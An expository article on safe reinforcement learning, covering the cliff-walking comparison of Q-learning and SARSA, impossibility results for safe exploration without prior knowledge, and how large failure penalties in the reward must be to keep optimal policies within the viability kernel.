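# Safe Reinforcement Learning in Unknown Environments

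## How an agent learns by trial and error, and what it means for it to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to high rewards. Programs that learned this way have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go. A bad move in a game may lose a few points, but a robot helicopter that tries the wrong action may crash, and an agent new to its surroundings cannot yet tell which actions are bad. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such an agent from doing harm, ideally from its first action onwards. Much of the subject concerns how much somebody has to know about the environment in advance to guarantee anything about the agent's safety.

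### The parts of the problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, compares two learning algorithms on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Gymnasium, a library of test environments, includes a version of this task called *Cliff Walking*, which has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. It moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time and loses one point per move. If it steps onto the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The attempt ends only when it reaches the goal.

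The agent's position is its *state*, and each of the four moves is an *action*. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is always negative in this grid. A change from one state to the next is a *transition*. Transitions in this grid are certain, so moving right from an open cell always has the same result. In most problems they are random, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. If it keeps searching with a low battery, it may find more cans, or it may run out of power and have to wait for rescue, which gives a reward of −3. Both examples are *Markov decision processes*, which are problems where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

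The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Since some tasks never end, the sum usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite, but it also makes later harms count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 that arrives on the twentieth step counts for about 13.5. The cliff task has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a thirteen-step walk that avoids the cliff has a return of −13.

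A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be as simple as a lookup table, and it can be partly random. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. An *action value*, $Q(s, a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy after that. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and most of Sutton and Barto's book is about how to do this.

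An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that it had underrated the others. So it has to *explore*, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn about it. Under a common rule called *ε-greedy*, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

Q-learning, one of the two algorithms in the cliff example, is proven to find the best policy provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and Barto point out that any method with such a guarantee in the general case needs at least this much. On the grid, this includes stepping off the cliff repeatedly from every cell beside it. A fall there only sends the agent back to the start, but the same requirement is unsafe for a helicopter, which can't simply start over after a crash.

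### Two algorithms at the edge of a cliff

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, both keep a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After each move they shift the entry for that move a little way towards a new estimate. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)]$$

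and SARSA uses

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t, A_t)]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The rules differ in a single term. Q-learning looks at the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. SARSA looks at the action the agent really takes next, including the random ones. (The name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) In the textbook's terms SARSA is *on-policy*, because it evaluates the policy that the agent is following, and Q-learning is *off-policy*.

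In the open cell directly above the last cliff cell, the goal is two moves away, right and then down, so moving right is worth −2. Moving down is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 points for the fall and then needs thirteen steps to reach the goal from the start. Suppose both tables already hold these best-case values, and the agent has just entered the cell from the left. To value that last move, Q-learning adds the −1 for the step to the best entry, −2, and gets −3. SARSA instead adds the entry for the move the agent makes next. Sutton and Barto set ε to 0.1, so one move in ten is random and a quarter of those go down. SARSA therefore gets −114 one time in forty, and about −5.9 on average over all four moves.

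The edge path runs past ten cells like this one. Each lowers SARSA's estimate of the path's total reward by at least two and a half points, whereas walking one row higher adds only two steps in total, and even walking along the top row adds four.

As expected, after an initial period, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which goes one cell up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. Its agent kept falling off because occasional random moves took it over the edge. The chance of passing ten edge cells without a random step down is $0.975^{10}$, or about 78 per cent, so more than one crossing in five ends in a fall, ignoring other random moves. SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per attempt. Expected SARSA, a later variant, computes the average over next moves directly instead of estimating it from sampled moves.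 On this grid, it kept SARSA's advantage over Q-learning and improved on SARSA across a wide range of step sizes.

Q-learning's table holds the right values for an agent that never moves at random, but the agent on the grid sometimes does. The danger comes from the exploration rule. SARSA does better because it takes that rule into account, but it cannot remove the danger. The cell to the right of the start is part of the cliff, so while ε stays at 0.1, even an agent that has learned everything about the grid has a one in forty chance of stepping off on its first move.

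### A safe result and a safe way of getting there

Turning exploration off after training reverses the ranking. Q-learning's agent now walks the edge in thirteen steps and never falls, because it no longer makes random moves. SARSA's agent never falls either, but it takes a longer path. Q-learning therefore has the better final policy, even though it did worse during training. Sutton and Barto add that if ε shrinks gradually, both algorithms end up on the thirteen-step path. The algorithms then differ only in how often their agents fell while learning it.

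SARSA also falls off the cliff repeatedly during training. Both algorithms begin with a table that contains no information about the cliff. If all the entries start at zero, every untried move looks better than any move the agent has tried, because all the rewards are negative. The agent will therefore eventually step off the cliff from each edge cell that it visits often. Eleven moves lead onto the cliff (ten downwards, and one to the right from the start), and the agent learns about each of them only by making it, because a plain table does not generalise from one cell to its neighbours.

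*Safe exploration* is the harder requirement that the agent stay within safety limits while it is still learning. In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto distinguish this challenge from the question of what the agent eventually learns, and they rank it among the most pressing areas for research. They consider keeping the probability of harm acceptably low to be the realistic aim, and most later work has adopted this weaker requirement.

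### Model-free does not mean without knowledge

An *environment model* describes how states follow from actions. For the grid, it would be a map with the cliff marked. *Model-based* methods use a model to plan ahead. Q-learning and SARSA are *model-free*, meaning they learn how good each move is without representing where it leads.

Whether an agent is model-free is independent of whether it starts with prior knowledge. A designer could write −113 into the eleven fatal entries before the agent's first move, and the agent would still be model-free. It would never step off the cliff by choice, but it would still occasionally do so at random unless the designer also removed those eleven moves from the random draw. A model-based agent may start with a blank model and fill it in from experience, in which case the model won't include the cliff until the agent has fallen. Some agents are only partly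 model-based. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses program that can predict the board after each of its own moves, because it has the rules, but has no model of its opponent.

An unknown environment is one for which the agent starts with no model. The agent may still have *prior knowledge*, which is anything true about the environment that it has before its first action there. This could be a cautious starting policy or the assumption that neighbouring states behave alike. Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge in the initial policy or the initial values, and advise against using the reward to specify how an agent should do its task.

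A simulator also contains a great deal of prior knowledge. When Sutton and Barto were writing, most applications trained their agents in simulation, where a crash does no damage. They warned that a simulation is often not accurate enough for the resulting policy to work safely in the real world, especially where the environment includes people.

### Safety and robustness

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "or", a method can count as safe reinforcement learning even if its agent causes damage during training and is safe only once deployed, so readers have to check whether a claim of safety covers learning, deployment or both.

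Safety, in the stricter sense, means keeping harm within a stated limit both during and after learning. Robustness means performing acceptably when the environment differs from the one the agent learned in.

The grid can show the difference between safety and robustness. Gymnasium's version has a slippery setting, off by default, in which a move sometimes goes at a right angle to the intended direction. Once Q-learning's agent has trained on the ordinary grid and stopped exploring, it is perfectly safe there. It is not robust, because the same policy will send it over the edge on the slippery grid. An agent can also be robust in its performance but unsafe. If the goal were worth enough points, an agent could earn a good return on every version of the grid while sometimes falling off on all of them.

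The literature often uses "safe" more loosely than this. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies at least four meanings: performing consistently, keeping to constraints, having the right objective, and allowing a human to intervene. Its definition extends García and Fernández's to cover all four, including robustness. That breadth suits the paper's checklist for practitioners but is less helpful for determining what a particular guarantee covers. A limit on harm can hold in one environment and fail in another, and a claim of robustness means little without a stated limit on how much the environment may change.

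### How the field first drew its map

García and Fernández sorted the existing methods into two groups. The first group changes the objective. The agent might maximise its worst outcome instead of its average one, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return subject to a constraint. The second group keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores. Some of these methods use outside knowledge, in the form of starting values, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, and others use a measure of risk to guide which actions the agent takes.

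García and Fernández acknowledged that the groups overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. SARSA does not fit well in either group. It has the same reward and exploration rule as Q-learning, and it is safer on the grid only because it evaluates a different policy. Still, the division makes it easier to see where each approach is weak. García and Fernández objected that constraints on the return do nothing to prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also said that an agent given starting knowledge will reach states where it has no information on how to act once it explores beyond what its teacher showed it.

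*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket. The paper treated this problem separately from a badly chosen objective, because a robot can still cause harm by acting on too little data even if its reward is exactly right. Robustness was another problem on the list, illustrated by a robot that learns its methods in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor.

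Amodei and colleagues noted that the usual exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger. An ε-greedy agent explores by picking actions at random, and an R-max agent treats whatever it has not tried as if it were good. They thought more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because following a bad plan for many steps may do more damage than making an occasional random move. Engineers often programmed safeguards by hand, such as having a helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubted that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

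Both groups of researchers concluded that the agent needs some outside knowledge. García and Fernández argued that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid every such state using only its own experience. Amodei and colleagues stressed how little knowledge might be enough. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs only a tiny amount of prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. People already have that knowledge, but an agent without it would have to get it from somewhere.

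## Why safety cannot be guaranteed with no assumptions at all

A short proof shows that an agent cannot do without outside knowledge. It needs only an environment with two actions.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to Heaven, a state where rewards are high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where they are low forever. Marcus Hutter had earlier used the same example, under the name "HeavenHell", in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* to show that no single agent can do well in every environment.

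The argument assumes that the agent's first choice is final, that nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two actions, and that it has nobody to ask. It also assumes that the guarantee must hold whichever action is the good one, so there are two possible worlds, identical except that the actions are swapped.

Suppose that Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, beginning with the first step, and that the agent acts for $T$ steps. It may choose at random, so let $p$ be the probability that it takes action 1. The two worlds look the same before the first action, which means that $p$ is the same in both. Where action 1 leads to Heaven, the best policy earns $T$ and the agent earns $pT$ on average. Its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, is therefore $(1-p)T$. In the mirror-image world its regret is $pT$, and

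$$(1-p)T + pT = T.$$

Since the two regrets add up to $T$, at least one of them must be $T/2$ or more. An agent that tosses a coin loses exactly $T/2$ on average in both worlds, and an agent that always picks the same action loses all of $T$ in one of them. (In Plaut and colleagues' version the rewards differ only from the second step, so an agent in Hell loses $T-1$ and the bound is $(T-1)/2$.)

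Researchers usually call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. In this example, the average loss stays at one half however long the agent runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the example to show that reinforcement learning in general is not learnable in this sense. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent can find out which world it is in only by taking the action that determines its future.

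### The price of never exploring

Suppose the agent also has a third action, which it knows is harmless, that gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves it in the same state. An agent that always takes this action enters neither Heaven nor Hell, and it loses $T/2$ in both worlds. Delaying the gamble doesn't change the expected loss. If the agent waits for $w$ steps and then chooses between the other two actions with equal probability, it loses $w/2$ while waiting and $(T-w)/2$ on average afterwards, for a total of $T/2$.

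Waiting and gambling lose the same amount of reward on average here, but the agent that waits loses $T/2$ for certain, while the gambler risks Hell. Anyone who cares about safety would choose to wait. If the harmless action gives a reward of $c$ per step, waiting forever loses $(1-c)T$, which is small when $c$ is 0.9 and large when $c$ is 0.1.

The agent can avoid Hell only because it has prior knowledge of which action is harmless. Without that knowledge, any agent has at least a one in three chance of going straight to Hell under some arrangement of the three actions.

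*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the dilemma with one author's childhood memory. He used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out all his life.

They also work through a case where an agent sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying it once on the first step is worthwhile because this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, on a scale where 1 means full reward forever. If the agent instead tries it on step 100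 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 is now 102/103. Another try isn't worth the lost reward, so the agent will never find out if the action starts giving 1 on step 200.

### Agents that try everything

A weaker guarantee would let the agent make mistakes, as long as it eventually acts as well as possible in the situation those mistakes have left it in. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this guarantee is dangerous.

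Let $V^*(h)$ be the best value any policy could achieve after the history $h$, and let $V^{\pi}(h)$ be the value of the agent's policy. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, $V^*(h) - V^{\pi}(h)$ goes to zero with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Both values start from the agent's present position, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal because nothing better is available there.

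The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, that the true environment is computable and never resets, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so the agent can never secure near-maximal rewards for ever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed, computable course of action for a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

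The relevant event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, always has some means of destroying itself.

The proof relies on a property called "Try Everything", which says that the agent must repeat every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent follows some dangerous course of action a hundred times and then never again. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the hundred-and-first attempt, which would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would never make that attempt in the other one either. It would then fall short of the best value there forever, which contradicts the guarantee.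 If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below one per cent.

A second theorem covers agents whose shortfall goes to zero only on average over time. For these agents, either destruction happens or it stops being accessible from situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

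Neither theorem specifies when the disaster happens, and neither applies to an agent without the guarantee, such as the one that stopped exploring after step 100. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration researchers should aim for a different guarantee, and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Being able to go back

Most exploration algorithms with guarantees rely on the environment being *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. Instead of assuming ergodicity, they required the agent to avoid states it may not be able to return from.

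Under their definition, a policy is *δ-safe* if, when somebody recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Similarly, a novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely after switching off the motor.

Leaving home can be unsafe even when a way back exists. For example, only one of two roads may lead home, and the agent may not know which. Planning with the average of the environments the agent considers possible does not solve this, because the average may contain a route home that some of them lack. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute,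 so it may rule out some safe exploration.

The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. A rover using ordinary exploration soon got stuck this way, and over 15,000 steps it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 3,214. With the required safety level δ set to 0.98, the reduction was 7,680. It was 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The cautious rovers learned more because they kept moving, but safe exploration was not possible at δ = 1. These figures come from one area, and the rover began with real height data and knew its own climbing limits.

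The requirement would not lead an agent to Heaven, because no route leads back from there either. At δ = 1, an agent with the three actions would always take the harmless one. An agent can also do harm and still be able to return. For example, a car that has hit a pedestrian can often still drive back to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the ability to return with a safety limit, and its experiments on simulated Martian terrain showed that neither was enough alone.

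### Three kinds of assumption that escape the argument

Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three kinds, each of which removes one of its premises.

Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error. The environment may reset after each episode, as the cliff grid in effect does after a fall, or it may be ergodic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines recoverability more generally, by comparing an agent that acts as badly as possible for $t$ steps and then switches to the best policy with one that followed the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the gap between how well the two can expect to do from then on shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Other researchers judge the agent only from the state it has reached, so a fatal mistake it has already made does not count against it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative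 Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in practice these approaches require either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. These conditions may suit a board game, but not surgery or the control of a spaceship.

Other work gives the agent prior knowledge, so that the actions no longer look alike. The remaining approach is outside help, usually from a mentor the agent can ask in unfamiliar situations. An agent with help still needs prior knowledge. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without some restriction on the mentor's policy, an agent that rarely asks for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Kosoy sees help as a way to pass on human knowledge that is too complex or intuitive to write down.

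### Ranking prior knowledge from weak to strong

The table lists six forms of prior knowledge, starting with the weakest, and what each would do for an agent that faces Heaven, Hell and the harmless action.

| Prior knowledge | What the agent knows | Result with the three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Similar situations have similar outcomes | No protection, because it has no outcomes to compare with yet |
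| A safe starting state | It is out of danger now | No protection, because it does not know which action keeps it there |
| A safe policy | One way of acting that avoids harm | Stays out of Hell, but loses $T/2$ if the policy is to wait |
| A simulator | An imitation in which mistakes do no damage | Finds Heaven if the simulator has the actions the right way round |
| Known rules | Which actions cause harm | Tries only the other two and loses at most 1/2 |
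| A full model | Where every action leads and what it pays | Goes straight to Heaven and loses nothing |

The order is approximate, because a perfect simulator is as useful as a full model, while a crude one may be less useful than a well-tested safe policy.

Weak assumptions become more useful in combination. Suppose the agent can measure its safety margin in each state it visits, and that the margins of two states a distance $d$ apart never differ by more than $Ld$. Such a margin function is called *Lipschitz* with constant $L$. If the margin at the start is 6 and $L$ is 2, the agent knows that every state within a distance of 3 is safe before it visits any of them. It can then take new measurements in those states and extend the known safe region.

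An agent needs a safe policy, not just a safe state, because it may be unable to stay in that state. A car at speed on an empty road is in no immediate danger, but it soon will be if the driver does not know how to brake. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this explicit by ruling out ending a run just before a violation. Every policy the agent uses while learning must therefore be able to keep it safe indefinitely.

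Recent methods still rely on a safe policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses one as a fallback when the agent is too uncertain, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a starting set of policies whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. If the rules are known, the agent doesn't have to discover what is harmful, but it still has to learn its task.

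### Objections

An engineer who judges that no real environment is as perverse as Heaven or Hell, where the best and worst actions look exactly alike, is already relying on prior knowledge. If a designer correctly believes with 99 per cent probability that action 1 leads to Heaven, an agent that takes it has an expected regret of $T/100$ instead of $T/2$. This large improvement depends on the 99 per cent being right, and one agent in a hundred still ends up in Hell. Traps also occur in realistic environments, as in the example of the rover's crater.

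The objection is stronger against Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Their agent has to do well in every computable environment, including one where the hundred-and-first jump off a roof brings endless reward, and few designers would want an agent that takes this possibility seriously. The theorem may not apply to an agent that considers a narrower set of environments, but then the true environment has to be in that set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies on this assumption even for an agent designed to avoid failures nobody has thought of. It also cites experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

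Simulators do not always remove the problem because, as Sutton and Barto warned, they are often not accurate enough. An agent trained in a simulator with Heaven and Hell swapped would go to Hell every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Failures are also the hardest part to simulate accurately, since engineers try to avoid them and so have little data about them. Kosoy is concerned with tasks for which a simulation leaves out too much of the physical world to be reliable for training. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after it leaves the laboratory. This is plausible, but both papers are theoretical and do not measure how often such gaps cause harm. For a machine with a narrow task in a controlled setting, a simulator that engineers have checked against the real system may well be good enough.

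Most physical quantities change gradually, so smoothness seems a mild assumption, but it is hard to know how gradually they change. In the example above, if $L$ is really 4 and not 2, only states within a distance of 1.5 are certain to be safe, and an agent that assumes 2 may enter an unsafe state. Observations alone can't determine $L$. The steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit, because there may be a steeper change between two measured points.

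SafeOpt is a well-known algorithm that tunes a system by testing only settings it calculates to be safe. Its guarantee requires an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which roughly measures how sharply the function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found it unclear how to derive such a bound in practice, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. Both papers favour an alternative that uses a Lipschitz constant, which engineers can interpret more easily. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this constant is also unknown and similarly hard to estimate.

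Some environments are not usefully smooth. On the cliff grid, a single step separates a reward of −1 from a reward of −100, so any valid $L$ is too large to show that even a neighbouring cell is safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that the right description of a situation can restore smoothness. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray was wider than 3 mm, a good description would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. But a person or earlier training must supply that description, or at least a reliable measure of similarity.

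Smoothness also helps less as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, $n$, increases. The regret bound for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which uses a mentor as well as smoothness, grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in $T$ steps. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 534,000 before constants and logarithms, more than half of $T$.

Even knowing the reward's Lipschitz constant $L$ may not be enough to guarantee safety. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 but possibly an arbitrarily large loss. The reward for committing is Lipschitz and is positive in the most familiar situation. Suppose the agent acts for $T$ rounds, and every situation it meets is at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Committing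 might give a reward of 1 everywhere, or it might give $1 - LT$ at that distance, and the agent cannot tell which by abstaining. An agent that never commits misses a total reward of $T$ in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least $LT - 1$ in the second. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if the situations come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm that learns only in a region around the familiar situation keeps its expected regret growing more slowly than $T$.

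## Penalising failure in the reward

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the agent fails, and then train the agent with an ordinary learning algorithm. This requires little prior knowledge, since someone only has to recognise a failure after it happens. The penalty does not make exploration safe, because the agent learns about it by failing, but it can make the final policy safe if it is large enough.

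How large the penalty must be depends partly on what happens after a failure. On the cliff grid, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so falling would waste a move even if the agent lost only the usual one point. If a fall ended the attempt instead, the agent would lose one point by stepping off the cliff at once and 13 by walking to the goal, so the best policy would be to jump. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 12 points to the usual one.

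### States from which failure can still be avoided

A designer can usually say which states count as failures, for example a car touching a wall. Other states are not failures but lead to one whatever the agent does, such as a car one metre from the wall at full speed. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot driving along a shelf. Every position on the shelf is in the kernel. The robot leaves the kernel when it drives over the edge, although it doesn't break until it hits the floor.

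This definition suits environments where each action has only one possible result, and researchers adapt it for environments where results are partly random. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a state only if some policy avoids failure from there against every disturbance an adversary could choose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition that excludes only the states where failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability.

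In an unknown environment, nobody can tell the agent where the kernel ends. A penalty is appealing because the designer only has to mark the failures, and the agent learns from experience which earlier states lead to them.

### How large the penalty has to be

Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty is enough under two main assumptions. Transitions must be deterministic, and from any state outside the viability kernel, failure must occur within some maximum number of steps $T_f$. For any penalty above some threshold $p^*$, every policy that maximises the penalised return then avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

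The proof compares the best state outside the kernel with the worst state inside it. Outside, the agent can collect rewards for at most $T_f$ more steps before it fails, and the penalty then lowers its return by at least $p\gamma^{T_f}$. A large enough $p$ therefore makes every such state as bad as the designer likes. Inside, a safe policy has the same value as before. Once leaving the kernel is worse than the worst way of staying in it, no optimal policy leaves. This gives the threshold

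$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

where $R_U$ is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that any state inside it has under the best safe policy. $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any other action.

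Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the designer assumes the worst, so that $R_U$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are 1 while $R_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\min}$ are 0. The threshold then depends only on the discount rate and the time to failure:

| Longest time to failure | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 23 | 13 |
| 50 steps | 2,147 | 68 |
| 100 steps | about 418,000 | 177 |

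The penalties are large because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 418,000 that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 11.

A designer who does not know the time to failure can easily set the penalty too low. If she expects failures within 10 steps and sets the penalty at 25, but the machine can take 100 steps to fail, the penalty is worth about 0.0007 when the agent makes the choice that leads to failure. An extra reward of 0.001 would outweigh it. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, and a smaller one often works, but the designer can't know in advance whether it will.

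One remedy is to penalise the robot as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. Penalising it when it leaves the shelf works better than penalising it when it hits the floor, because the penalty is not delayed and so is not discounted. This requires more prior knowledge, since the designer has to recognise a state from which the robot cannot recover.

Discounting the future less also lowers the penalty needed, up to a point. In the shelf example, the robot loses one point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains one per unit while falling. With the values Massiani and colleagues plot, the drive from the edge to the far end takes five units and the fall takes one, so without discounting the penalty has to exceed 6. If rewards lose about 63 per cent of their weight per unit of time, the threshold drops to 4.4, because discounting reduces the total points lost on the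 long drive. If rewards lose more than 99 per cent, the threshold rises to 59.

The assumption about the time to failure always holds in environments with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, but in continuous time it conflicts with another common assumption, that the dynamics are Lipschitz. In a Lipschitz model, a pole tilted slightly too far for the motor to right it can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic near the boundary. For example, one model of a honeybee's landing predicts that the bee never touches down, but real bees land because they extend their legs.

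The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum. When a neural network estimates the values, changing the estimate for a fatal state can also change the estimates for safe states, and the proof no longer applies. Most modern applications use such networks, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough for them.

### Rewards that make failure tempting

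The threshold depends as much on the rest of the reward as on the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues computed exact thresholds for a simplified satellite, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Its task was to reach a stable orbit at distance 10 and stay there, and the discount rate was 0.6.

When the satellite received a reward only for being at rest at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough to make it avoid failure. A more generous reward gave 1 whenever the distance was between 9 and 11, whatever the speed. A satellite moving too fast to avoid failure could then collect rewards as it crossed this band, so the penalty had to be 111. A third version subtracted reward for moving fast and for using the thruster. This lowered the value of some safe states so much that the penalty had to be 136 to keep failure from being the better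 option.

Designers add these extra terms because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take very long to find it. Massiani and colleagues conclude that rewards inside the viability kernel and penalties outside it do not harm safety, but that penalties inside it or rewards outside it can raise the threshold. Designers need at least a rough idea of where the kernel lies to apply this rule.

### Policies that stay random

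An optimal policy in the theorem need not be random, but many learning algorithms deliberately keep some randomness. A common method adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to this case. No finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action some probability, but a large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level. An agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. Similarly, the Q-learning agent on the cliff grid stopped falling once it stopped exploring.

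They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tipping more than 90 degrees from upright. The reward encouraged the pendulum to lean at 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it up. The trained agents leaned towards the target but stopped before the angle at which falling became unavoidable, and those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. But higher temperatures require higher penalties, since a large enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

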